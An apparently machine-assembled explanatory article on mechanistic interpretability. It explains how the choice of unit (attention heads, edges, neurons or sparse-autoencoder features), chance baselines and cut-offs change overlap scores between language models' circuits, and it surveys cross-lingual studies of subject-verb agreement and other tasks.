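# How the choice of heads, neurons, edges or features affects whether two mechanisms count as the same

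## What is compared when two circuits are compared

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the network computes those probabilities, and much of the work in this field is finding circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a small set of a model's components and connections that still achieves most of the full model's performance on some task. The paper adds that this definition depends on the method, because representing the network differently or choosing its parts differently yields a different circuit.

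Researchers compare circuits to find out whether a model performs a task in one way or in several. They extract one circuit from a set of prompts and another from a changed version of those prompts, for example one that has been reworded or translated. Then they count how many parts the two circuits share.

Subject-verb agreement is a common test case. In English, "The keys on the cabinet" takes "are" and "The key on the cabinet" takes "is", so the model has to use the number of the first noun and ignore the second, which is closer to the verb. Spanish poses the same problem with "Las llaves del armario" and "La llave del armario", which take "están" and "está". However, an ordinary English verb changes only in the third person singular (speak, speaks), while Spanish has a separate ending for almost every person (hablo, hablas, habla). A model that handles both languages could therefore determine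 the verb's number in one way or in two. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* that explanations and interventions worked out in English may carry over to other languages if the circuitry is shared, but may fail there if it is not.

### Components and edges

The models in these studies are transformers. For each token of the prompt, a transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers, it has 2,304 numbers.

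Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A head computes weights over the positions up to and including its own and copies a weighted mixture of information from them, so a head at the end of the prompt can copy information from the position of "keys". An MLP block processes information at one position at a time. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the same division in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Each head and MLP block takes the current vector in the residual stream as input and adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

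Because every output is added to what came before, the input to any head or block is the sum of the token's own vector and the outputs of everything earlier, which makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses attention heads and MLP blocks, together called components, as the nodes, and draws an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. Edges are finer units than components, because removing an edge takes a head's output away from one later component, while removing the head takes it away from all of them.

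Counting components is easy. Gemma-2-2B has 8 heads and one MLP block in each of its 26 layers, which makes 234. Counting edges requires a convention, because a head has three inputs: the query and the key, which together determine the positions it draws on, and the value, which determines what it copies from them. Most researchers draw a separate edge into each. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the counting rule of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, then gives

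$$\tfrac{3}{2}L(L-1)H^2 + 2L(L+1)H + \tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1) + L(H+1) + 1$$

edges. The first term counts edges between heads. The second counts edges that join a head to an MLP block or to the token embedding (the vector with which each position starts), the third those that join embedding and blocks to one another, and the rest run into the output. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI on which much circuit research has relied, the total is 32,491. For Gemma-2-2B it is 74,218.

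The number of edges in a model's graph depends heavily on how the nodes are defined. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate node for each component at each token position, and the graph of GPT-2 small then averages about 593,000 edges on one set of short sentences.

### Neurons, superposition and learned features

An MLP block multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each hidden value is a neuron. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons per block and 239,616 in all. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so researchers can look up which tokens it makes more likely. For example, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024)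 describes a neuron in the older Gemma 2B that favours plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they take large values on text about many unrelated things. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual explanation, which is that training pushes a model to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. The model can do this through superposition, in which each concept has a direction in activation space, a particular pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A neuron that appears in both the English and the Spanish circuit may therefore be there for two different reasons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, observe a similar problem with attention heads, where two tasks can share a head even though they rely on different features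 inside it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a second, small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ is a function that allows no negative values. Training pushes the reconstruction $\tilde h$ towards $h$ while keeping nearly all the entries of $z$ at zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times as long, which leaves room for each concept to have an entry to itself. Those entries are the features. To interpret one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues display for "The keys on the cabinet" in Gemma-2-2B appears to become active at the end of plural noun subjects,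 which is just the sort of part an account of agreement would want.

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features it divides a model's activations into. For Gemma-2-2B, Google's public Gemma Scope collection includes an SAE with 16,384 features for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, or 425,984 features in total. Li and Subramani also tried a wider set, which has 1,703,936 features for the same model. The SAEs don't reconstruct the activations exactly, and on their prompts the narrower ones left between 6% (at the first layer) and 53% (near the end of the model) of the variance unexplained. They added the missing remainder back as a fixed error term so that the model's output stayed the same, but no feature represents what the model computes in that remainder.

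A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so that its features represent the block's computation rather than its activations at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer contribute to the predicted outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and builds an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the likely next tokens, and the errors, meaning the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions. The weight of an edge is the direct effect of one node on another. These weights are exact because the method freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their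 values on the prompt, which makes each feature's input a weighted sum of earlier nodes.

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't explain why a head copied from one position and not another. This is a serious omission for agreement, since some component has to move the grammatical number of "keys" from several positions back. Kamath and colleagues have since developed a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs. A graph can also miss important mechanisms when much of the influence flows through error nodes.

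### Finding a circuit

Circuit finding starts with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", produces the behaviour of interest. The corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", has the same form but calls for the opposite answer. Researchers also choose a metric, a single number that measures the behaviour. A common one is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

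Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If "key" replaces "keys", only the number of the subject changes, so the circuit leaves out parts that do the same work on both prompts, such as any that detect that a verb is due. An English circuit and a Spanish one are comparable only if the two corruptions remove the same information. The prompts also have to line up token by token, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà built their Spanish set from nouns and verbs that the model represents as single tokens, after prompting GPT-4 for candidates.

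The basic experiment is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. One run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt supply the activations of every part. In the third, the researcher takes one of those prompts, swaps in a single part's activation from the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Suppose the part is a head, and the swap goes from the clean run into the corrupted one. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the recovery score of Gidi and colleagues is

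$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. If the model scores 4 on clean prompts and −4 on corrupted ones, and patching the head brings the corrupted score up to −1, the head recovers 3 of the 8 points, or 0.375.

Swapping a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Swapping a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the part is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry the subject's grammatical number and either is enough to produce the behaviour, noising one of them may change little, while denoising either has a large effect.

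Every part needs its own run, which is tolerable for 234 components and expensive for 74,218 edges or 239,616 neurons. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the cost with a gradient. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $s$ is the clean prompt, and $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed. The score multiplies the change in $u$'s output by a gradient, which measures how steeply $L$ rises or falls when the input to $v$ changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. Researchers can use the same method to score components, neurons or SAE features by taking the gradient at the part's own activation.

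EAP only approximates patching, sometimes poorly for single edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27) between EAP scores and true patching effects on a small model. Even so, EAP matched circuits worked out by hand better overall than a slower method built on real patching. EAP's best-known failure occurs where the metric is locally flat, because the gradient and therefore the score are near zero even if a full swap would change the answer. To fix this, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over a few blends of the corrupted and clean inputs; five are enough in practice. EAP-IG had the best average results in tests by Mueller and colleagues, and *Beyond Patching*, late in 2026, still presents both methods as standard.

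To turn scores into a circuit, researchers have to decide how many parts to keep, and there is no natural cutoff. Some keep every part above a threshold, and others keep the top few per cent. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov built circuits of many sizes, from 30 edges upwards, aiming for one or two per cent of GPT-2 small's edges. They ranked edges by absolute score to include those that matter because they push the model towards the wrong answer.

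The last step is a check of faithfulness: does the circuit, without the rest of the model, behave as the model does? In the usual test the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. If $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ its score on corrupted ones and $m$ the circuit's score, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

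A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted input. With the scores of 4 and −4 from above, a circuit that reaches 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.85, the level Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed for. Researchers can also ablate (remove) a part by setting it to zero or to its average value. Zero is the more questionable choice, because a model may never produce it in normal operation and may break for that reason alone. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits and measured the loss of accuracy. In their results, zero and average values matched closely for components (a correlation of 0.97) and somewhat less closely for neurons (0.80 to 0.86).

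### Scoring the overlap

Once there is an English circuit $A$ and a Spanish circuit $B$, the usual measure of their similarity is the Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no components. Suppose each circuit has 24 components, about a tenth of those in Gemma-2-2B, and 20 appear in both. The two circuits then have 28 distinct components between them, and the index is 20/28, or 0.71. Whether 0.71 is high depends on how much two random sets of 24 components would overlap, and on how much two circuits that both come from English prompts overlap.

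Some studies skip the cut-off and correlate the scores of all the parts, as Gidi and colleagues do with attention heads. Either way, the researcher must first choose the unit of analysis, meaning the kind of part to compare. The four common units are heads, neurons, edges and features, and their counts within a single model differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

| Unit | One part is | Number in Gemma-2-2B |
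|---|---|---|
| Component | an attention head or a whole MLP block | 234 |
| Edge | a connection from one component to a later one | 74,218 |
| Neuron | one hidden value inside an MLP block | 239,616 |
| Feature | one entry of a sparse autoencoder | 425,984 (one public set) |

The index can be computed for any row of the table, so the same model and the same set of English and Spanish prompts can give four different overlap scores.

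## Why one pair of circuits gets different overlap scores at different units

Some of the disagreement between units reflects a real difference between the circuits. Two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently, so their edge overlap is correctly lower than their component overlap. The rest comes from how the score is calculated. The Jaccard index of two random sets tends to rise with the share of available parts each set contains, and a circuit usually contains a far larger share of a model's components than of its edges.

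### Components and the edges between them

Suppose heads A and B sit in an early layer and heads C and D in a later one. On English prompts the circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→D. On Spanish prompts it consists of A→D and B→C. Both circuits contain all four heads, so their Jaccard index computed on heads is 4/4, or 1. They share no edges, so their Jaccard index computed on edges is 0/4, or 0. A researcher would therefore report one mechanism when comparing heads and two when comparing edges.

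Node overlap and edge overlap can differ more in larger circuits. Twenty components in twenty different layers form 190 pairs, which allows up to 190 edges if each pair gets one. If two circuits both use all 20 components but each takes 40 of the 190 edges at random, they will share about 8.4 edges on average. Their node Jaccard is then 1, while their edge Jaccard is about 0.12.

Two circuits that share an edge also share the two components it connects, given the usual convention that a circuit's components are the ends of its edges. Two circuits with no common component therefore have no common edge.

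The edge Jaccard of two circuits is usually lower than their node Jaccard, but it can be higher. Suppose two circuits share five components and all ten edges among them, and each has one further edge that leads to a component of its own. The edge Jaccard is 10/12, or 0.83, and the node Jaccard is 5/7, or 0.71. The further edges and their components add two parts to each union, but the circuits share ten edges and only five components. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of models that grade text, call the edge version the stricter of the two, but one of their own comparisons gives it the higher score. When they reworded one set of grading instructions for Gemma-3-12B and kept the top 50 edges, the circuits for the old and new wording had an edge Jaccard of 0.54 and a node Jaccard of 0.51.

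Edges can be divided further by token position. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models do arithmetic and check it, compares edges separately at each position in the prompt. If A→C matters at the fourth token in one condition and at the sixth in the other, the edge Jaccard is 1 when positions are ignored and 0 when they count. In comparisons across languages or wordings, a position-level score could therefore drop just because the words are in a different order. Feldhus and colleagues also rank edges by position, but they merge all edges between the same two components before comparing circuits.

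### What passes along an edge

Two conditions can use the same edge but different directions in the vector it carries. For example, with vectors of two numbers, the English corruption might change A's output by (1, 0) while the gradient at C is (2, 0). The EAP score of A→C is the dot product of the two, which is 2. In Spanish the change might be (0, 1) and the gradient (0, 2), which also gives a score of 2. The edge then enters both circuits with the same score, even though the two directions are at right angles. If each direction corresponds to one feature, say one for a plural subject and another for a third-person subject, the feature Jaccard is 0 while the component and edge scores are both 1.

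Real cases are likely to fall in between. Feldhus and colleagues inspected the transcoder features of MLP blocks in Gemma-3-12B while it rated the grammar of sentences from 1 to 5. From layer 25 to layer 40, most of the strongest features were active on every prompt and seemed to signal that a number should come next. In layer 47, one feature was among the strongest for ungrammatical sentences but not for grammatical ones. This reading relies on manual inspection, but it shows how one block can do partly different work on different prompts. If a block has four active features in each of two conditions and three are common to both, the feature Jaccard is 3/5, but the block still counts as one shared component.

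The features of a transcoder that models a single MLP block subdivide that block, as neurons do. Two circuits that share one of these features also share the block.

### Features that several components can write

An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the running total at its layer, which doesn't show what each component added, so its features don't subdivide components in this way.

Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for a plural subject. In English, head A adds (3, 0) and head B adds nothing. In Spanish, B adds (3, 0) and A adds nothing. The total is (3, 0) in both languages, so the SAE computes the same features. The head Jaccard is 0 and the feature Jaccard is 1. Both scores are correct, because the model uses different heads to fetch the subject's number in the two languages, but every later component receives the same information.

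Features are therefore not simply a finer unit than heads, and a feature score can be higher or lower than a head score. The location of the features also matters. Hanna and colleagues describe a method for finding feature circuits that takes features from the embeddings, each layer's attention block and MLP block, and points in the residual stream. Only the MLP features in such a circuit belong to a single component of the usual graph, because a feature of an attention block combines the outputs of several heads.

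### Chance overlap

The previous section left open whether a Jaccard index of 0.71 is high for two circuits of 24 components each. One way to judge is to ask what two random circuits would score. Suppose that one circuit contains each part of the model with probability $p$ and the other, independently, with probability $q$. Any given part is in both with probability $pq$. It is in at least one with probability $p + q - pq$, where the last term removes the parts counted twice. Dividing one by the other gives

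$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that this is the exact expected value of the index. They studied whether two species occur on the same islands, but the mathematics is the same. In their proof, whatever the size of the union, each part in it is shared with probability $pq/(p+q-pq)$, so the expected fraction of the union that is shared has the same value. (If both sets are empty, they define the index to equal this value too.) The expected index therefore depends only on the densities $p$ and $q$, not on the total number of parts.

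When the densities are equal, the formula becomes $p/(2-p)$:

| Share of parts in each circuit | Chance Jaccard |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

The 24 components were about 10% of those in Gemma-2-2B, so two random circuits of that size would score 0.05 on average, far below the observed 0.71. If each circuit had contained 80% of the components, two random circuits would have scored 0.67 on average.

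Circuits often include a large fraction of the components, because a component joins the circuit as soon as any one of its edges does. If each component has 100 edges and a random circuit contains 1% of all edges, the probability that a given component has at least one edge in the circuit is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 0.63. Two such random circuits have an expected edge Jaccard of 0.005 and an expected node Jaccard of 0.46. Someone who saw only the raw scores might conclude that the circuits use many of the same components but wire them differently, even though the circuits are unrelated.

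Real circuits concentrate their edges on fewer components, but the effect is still large. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small. Each uses less than 4% of the edges, but they contain 68% and 73% of the components. Their node Jaccard is 0.64, against 0.54 by chance. Their edge Jaccard is 0.041, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. The formula gives 0.019 for chance, or about 46 shared edges, but the two circuits share 96.

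To decide whether such a gap could be an accident, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution. If a model has $N$ parts and the circuits contain $n$ and $K$ of them, the probability of exactly $k$ shared parts is

$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

and adding up the terms from the observed $k$ upwards gives the probability of an overlap at least that large. Take two circuits of five parts that share four, for a Jaccard of 4/6. If the model has only ten parts, random circuits do at least this well about 10% of the time. With a thousand parts the probability is below one in a billion. The test has a limit in the other direction, though. With tens of thousands of edges, even a small excess is significant: the 96 shared edges above are more than seven standard deviations from the expected 46, and they are still only 4% of the union.

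Two ways of correcting an overlap score for chance can rank units differently. Chung and colleagues subtract the expected value, so unrelated sets score 0. Feldhus and colleagues divide by a chance level, the 99th percentile of many random overlaps. In one of their comparisons on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the edge Jaccard was 0.31, or 125 times its chance level, and the component Jaccard was 0.55, or 5.9 times its chance level. Edges therefore score much higher after division, but subtracting the same chance levels puts components ahead, at about 0.46 compared with 0.31 for edges.

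The overlap expected by chance also depends on the pool from which the random circuits are drawn. Two random circuits of 100 edges drawn from all 74,218 edges of Gemma-2-2B have an expected Jaccard of about 0.0007. If only 1,000 edges ever receive a noticeable score on prompts of this kind, and the circuits are drawn from those, the expected Jaccard is 0.05. The smaller pool gives a harder test, and probably a fairer one, since some edges appear in circuits for almost any task. Hanna and colleagues say that the edge from the input to the first MLP block, for example, is often crucial.

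Overlap scores from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some papers don't use the Jaccard index. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares circuits made of individual parameters and reports the share of one circuit that another covers. By chance, a circuit with 5% of the parameters would cover 5% of any other, and the paper's circuits for different datasets cover 13% to 18% of each other. For two circuits of equal size $s$ with $t$ shared parts, the Jaccard index is $t/(2s-t)$, so these results correspond to Jaccard scores of 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.026 by chance.

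### Within-condition overlap

Chance gives a floor for the score, and the ceiling is in practice below 1 because circuit finding is noisy. Suppose a model uses the same 100 parts in English and Spanish, and each extraction independently finds each part with probability 0.8 and never includes a wrong one. Each circuit then has about 80 parts, of which about 64 are in both, so the Jaccard index is about 64/96, or 0.67. A researcher who expected 1 would conclude that a third of the mechanism differs between the languages.

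The remedy is to measure the overlap of two circuits from the same condition. Researchers split the English prompts into two halves, extract a circuit from each, and compute the overlap index. This within-condition overlap shows how similar two circuits look when only the sample of prompts differs. Feldhus and colleagues repeat the random split ten times, then compare the overlap between tasks with this ceiling and with a random floor.

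Both limits differ from one unit to another, and so raw scores at two units can't be compared. An invented example:

| | Components | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Chance overlap | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| English against Spanish | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Within-condition overlap | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Relative to what was possible, the two languages agree equally well on components and edges. The component overlap of 0.72 is halfway between 0.54 and 0.90, and the edge overlap of 0.26 is halfway between 0.02 and 0.50. On the raw scores alone, the languages seem to share most of their components but only a quarter of their edges.

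The ceiling has to be measured on about as much data as the circuits being compared. On one of Feldhus and colleagues' tasks, the within-condition edge overlap of Gemma-3-12B was 0.22 with 145 prompt pairs and 0.47 with 500. A ceiling measured on halves of a dataset will tend to be too low for circuits extracted from all of it, so the overlap between conditions can exceed it. A low ceiling may mean that the scores are noisy, or that the model has several equivalent routes and each half of the data happens to favour a different one. Feldhus and colleagues give the second explanation for some of their results on larger models.

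### The cut-off

All of these numbers depend on how many parts the researcher keeps. Suppose the four most important heads, ranked, are a, b, c, d in English and b, a, d, c in Spanish. Keeping only the top head from each list gives a Jaccard of 0. Keeping the top two gives 1, the top three 2/4, and all four 1 again. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) says that the criteria for deciding whether a component belongs to a circuit were not well defined, and that an exact number for the similarity of two circuits was hard to justify. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten highest-ranked heads were the same for two tasks, a Jaccard of 5/15, but there was no special reason to stop at ten.

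Loosening the cut-off must eventually raise the score to 1, when both circuits contain the whole model, but before that the score can rise or fall. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in a set of prompts and found that the overlap of EAP circuits fell as they kept more edges. This could happen if the top few edges are stable and the ranking further down is mostly noise. Feldhus and colleagues saw the opposite when they reworded a prompt for Qwen2.5-7B. The edge Jaccard rose from 0.63 with 50 edges to 0.73 with 200. When Li and Subramani tightened one of their two thresholds, the mean overlap between tasks dropped from about 0.38 to nearly zero under one scoring method, as the circuits shrank.

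Comparing units also requires deciding what to hold constant. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 100 components are 43% of all components, but the top 100 edges are 0.1% of all edges. Keeping the top 10% of each gives both units the same chance overlap, 0.05, but the edge circuit then has more than 7,000 edges, too many to call it a small subgraph. Plotting the overlap score at many cut-offs, next to the chance level at each, avoids having to pick one.

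### A small circuit inside a large one

Spanish verbs have more endings than English ones, so a model might use its whole English agreement circuit for Spanish and add heads to handle grammatical person. If the English circuit has 10 heads and the Spanish one has the same 10 plus 15 more, the Jaccard index is 10/25, or 0.4. Two circuits of 14 heads that share 8 also score 0.4 (8/20), even though neither contains the other.

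A second index, intersection over minimum (IoM), separates the two cases. It divides the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 10/10 in the first case and 8/14, or 0.57, in the second. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports both indices for a set of tasks that includes reversing, swapping and shifting. The circuits for those three have Jaccard values of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoM values of around 0.60. These IoM values are not evidence that one circuit is largely inside another, because two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard of $J$ always have an IoM of $2J/(1+J)$, which is 0.53 to 0.59 here. The IoM adds information only when it is well above that value.

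A large circuit also covers much of a small one by chance. In a model with 150 components, a random circuit of 105 will contain about 70% of any circuit of 15, so the chance level for IoM is the density of the larger circuit. The Jaccard index stays low for circuits of such different sizes. It can't exceed 15/105, or 0.14, even if the larger circuit contains all 15 components, and its chance level is about 0.10.

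Hanna and colleagues tried a directional version, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains, computed in each direction. It showed that their circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) was large and covered many of the other circuits. It also overstated that task's similarity to unrelated ones, such as choosing a year later than a given year.

Every index so far gives each part equal weight, however much it matters. Suppose two circuits have four edges each and share only one, which has a score of 10 in both, while the other edges have scores of 1. The Jaccard index is 1/7, or 0.14. A weighted version adds up the smaller of the two scores for every edge, counting a missing edge as 0, and divides by the sum of the larger scores, which gives 10/16, or 0.63. Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that takes the scores into account, and ask researchers to publish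 every edge's score along with the circuit so that others can compute it.

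## Languages compared by heads, by neurons and by learned features

Most studies of whether languages share a mechanism compare only one type of unit, such as attention heads, neurons or learned features, and they usually use different models and tasks. Their results seem to conflict. Heads look largely shared between languages, the best-known neuron results concern neurons specific to one language, and feature studies report both shared and language-specific parts.

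### Attention heads

Gemma 2B uses some of the same attention heads for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched the output of every head at the last position of the prompt, with English sentences and then with Spanish ones. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb in English and was also a main contributor in Spanish. Head 4 in layer 17 helped in both languages, and head 7 in the same layer pushed towards the wrong verb in both.

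They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the layer-13 head's outputs. The first direction separated singular subjects from plural ones in both languages. Adding the direction from English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences with a singular subject made the model switch to the plural verb, and subtracting it on sentences with a plural subject made the model switch to the singular verb. In Gemma-2-2B, head 3 in layer 19 plays the same role. There the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it completely only for plural subjects.

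The English and Spanish circuits share their most important head but not all the neurons that come after it. The MLP block in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish than in English, and some of its neurons are specific to languages other than English.

Gidi and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models from five families. They used artificial prompts, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They gave every head a recovery score and correlated the absolute scores of two languages within the same model, so a head counts as important whether it helps or hinders the right ending. Among the 24 languages that change the verb to match the subject, the correlation averaged 0.59. It varied a good deal between language pairs (standard deviation 0.32) and between contrasts, from 0.50 for "they" to "we" up to 0.69 for "I"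 to "you". They give no within-language correlation, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.59 and 1 is noise from samples of 50 prompts.

In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, the present-tense verb does not change with the subject, so the recovery score, which compares two verb forms, can't be computed. For comparisons with these languages, Gidi and colleagues measured how much patching a head raises the logit of the right form. On this measure, the 24 conjugating languages resembled one another more than they resembled the other four. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share agreement heads where the grammar requires agreement. However, when the clean and corrupted prompts have the same answer, patching can only slightly raise or lower that answer's logit. The scores may then be mostly noise, which would also produce low correlations. The four languages' low similarity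 to one another is also consistent with this explanation.

English is a useful test because its verb changes only in the third person singular. In all six models, English looked more like the conjugating languages on contrasts that involve "he" than on contrasts where the verb stays the same. This supports the grammatical explanation but doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the contrasts where the verb stays the same are again those with a single answer.

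Gidi and colleagues also checked whether shared heads do the same job. For each head among the top 20 in two languages, they measured its attention to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. These profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93 across languages, but a high value is easy to reach with only three categories. The average profiles of heads in conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which Gidi and colleagues treat as clearly different (average attention of 0.29 against 0.18 on the pronoun), have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

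*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English with Chinese on indirect object identification (IOI). After "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that stop later heads from attending to it, and "name mover" heads that copy the other name. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each head made a sizeable contribution on 50 prompts in each language. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72.

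As a control, they correlated the counts for English IOI with those for an unrelated English task, forming the past tense, and got 0.48. This is a baseline, like chance overlap for the Jaccard index, and it is far from zero because some heads are active on almost any prompt. The evidence for a shared IOI mechanism is therefore the difference between 0.72 and 0.48, together with a patching check in which the important heads had the same roles in both languages.

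Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture. Each model had learned only one language. The researchers compared the roles of heads, because head 5 in layer 5 of one model has no particular relation to head 5 in layer 5 of the other, and counting shared heads would be meaningless. Both models had nearly the same roles in the same order. One difference was that GPT-2 has heads that lower the score of the name the name movers copy, while CPM has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. This comparison treats mechanisms as the same if their heads have the same functions, so the result depends on how finely researchers describe what each head does.

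In the past-tense task, English needs a new verb form ("Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked"), while Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that handles both languages, one head that copies the verb was often active in both. Another head, which promotes past-tense forms, was often active only in English, and the MLP blocks contributed to the verb ending only in English. The Chinese evidence is weaker because the model ranked the right verb first on only 26% of the Chinese prompts, compared with 58% of the English ones.

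Heads that two languages share can still carry different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) analyses the signals that components send one another in mGPT, a multilingual model, as it performs IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts clustered mainly by sentence template and then, within each template, by language, a difference that comparing heads alone would miss.

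### Heads that set the output language

Some heads help determine which language the model writes in. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For German, the clean prompt was a German passage and the corrupted prompt was the same passage in English, and the correct continuation was in German for both. They replaced each head's output on the English passage with its average output on German passages and measured how much more likely the first German token became. They did the same for French, Italian and Spanish, and kept the ten heads with the largest effect for each language.

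In the 8B model, the Jaccard indices between languages ranged from 0.33 to 0.67. With ten heads per language, this means each pair of languages shared five to eight heads. Two random sets of ten would have an index below 0.01 on average, and would share five heads less than once in a million draws.

French overlapped less with the other three languages in all three models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data led the models to develop some heads just for French. Consistent with this, removing important language heads made German text harder to predict but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models, so these models may have additional ways of predicting French. The cut-off may also contribute to the lower overlap. If French scores are spread over more heads, the tenth and eleventh heads will have similar scores, and which one makes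 the list will partly depend on chance.

Lasnier and colleagues compared what one of these shared heads writes in different languages. Their models also contain planted trigger phrases that switch the output to French or German, so they had two ways to make a model write each language. The head's average output was usually similar across the two ways of producing the same language, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80 and one exception at 0.13. The similarity between French and German was closer to zero, so the same head writes in different directions for the two languages.

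In the agreement task, by contrast, one head wrote the same direction in English and Spanish. It can do this because a plural subject is plural in both languages, whereas a head that signals the output language has to write something different for each one.

### Neurons that prefer one language

Many neuron studies start by looking for neurons that serve a particular language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common method, a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and record how often each neuron is active, meaning that its value after the activation function is above zero. If $p^k$ is the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active, and there are $l$ languages, then

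$$p'^{k} = \frac{p^k}{\sum_{m=1}^{l} p^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p'^{k}\log p'^{k}$$

The first step turns the activation rates into shares that add up to 1. The second computes the entropy of these shares, which is high when the shares are equal and low when one language has most of the total.

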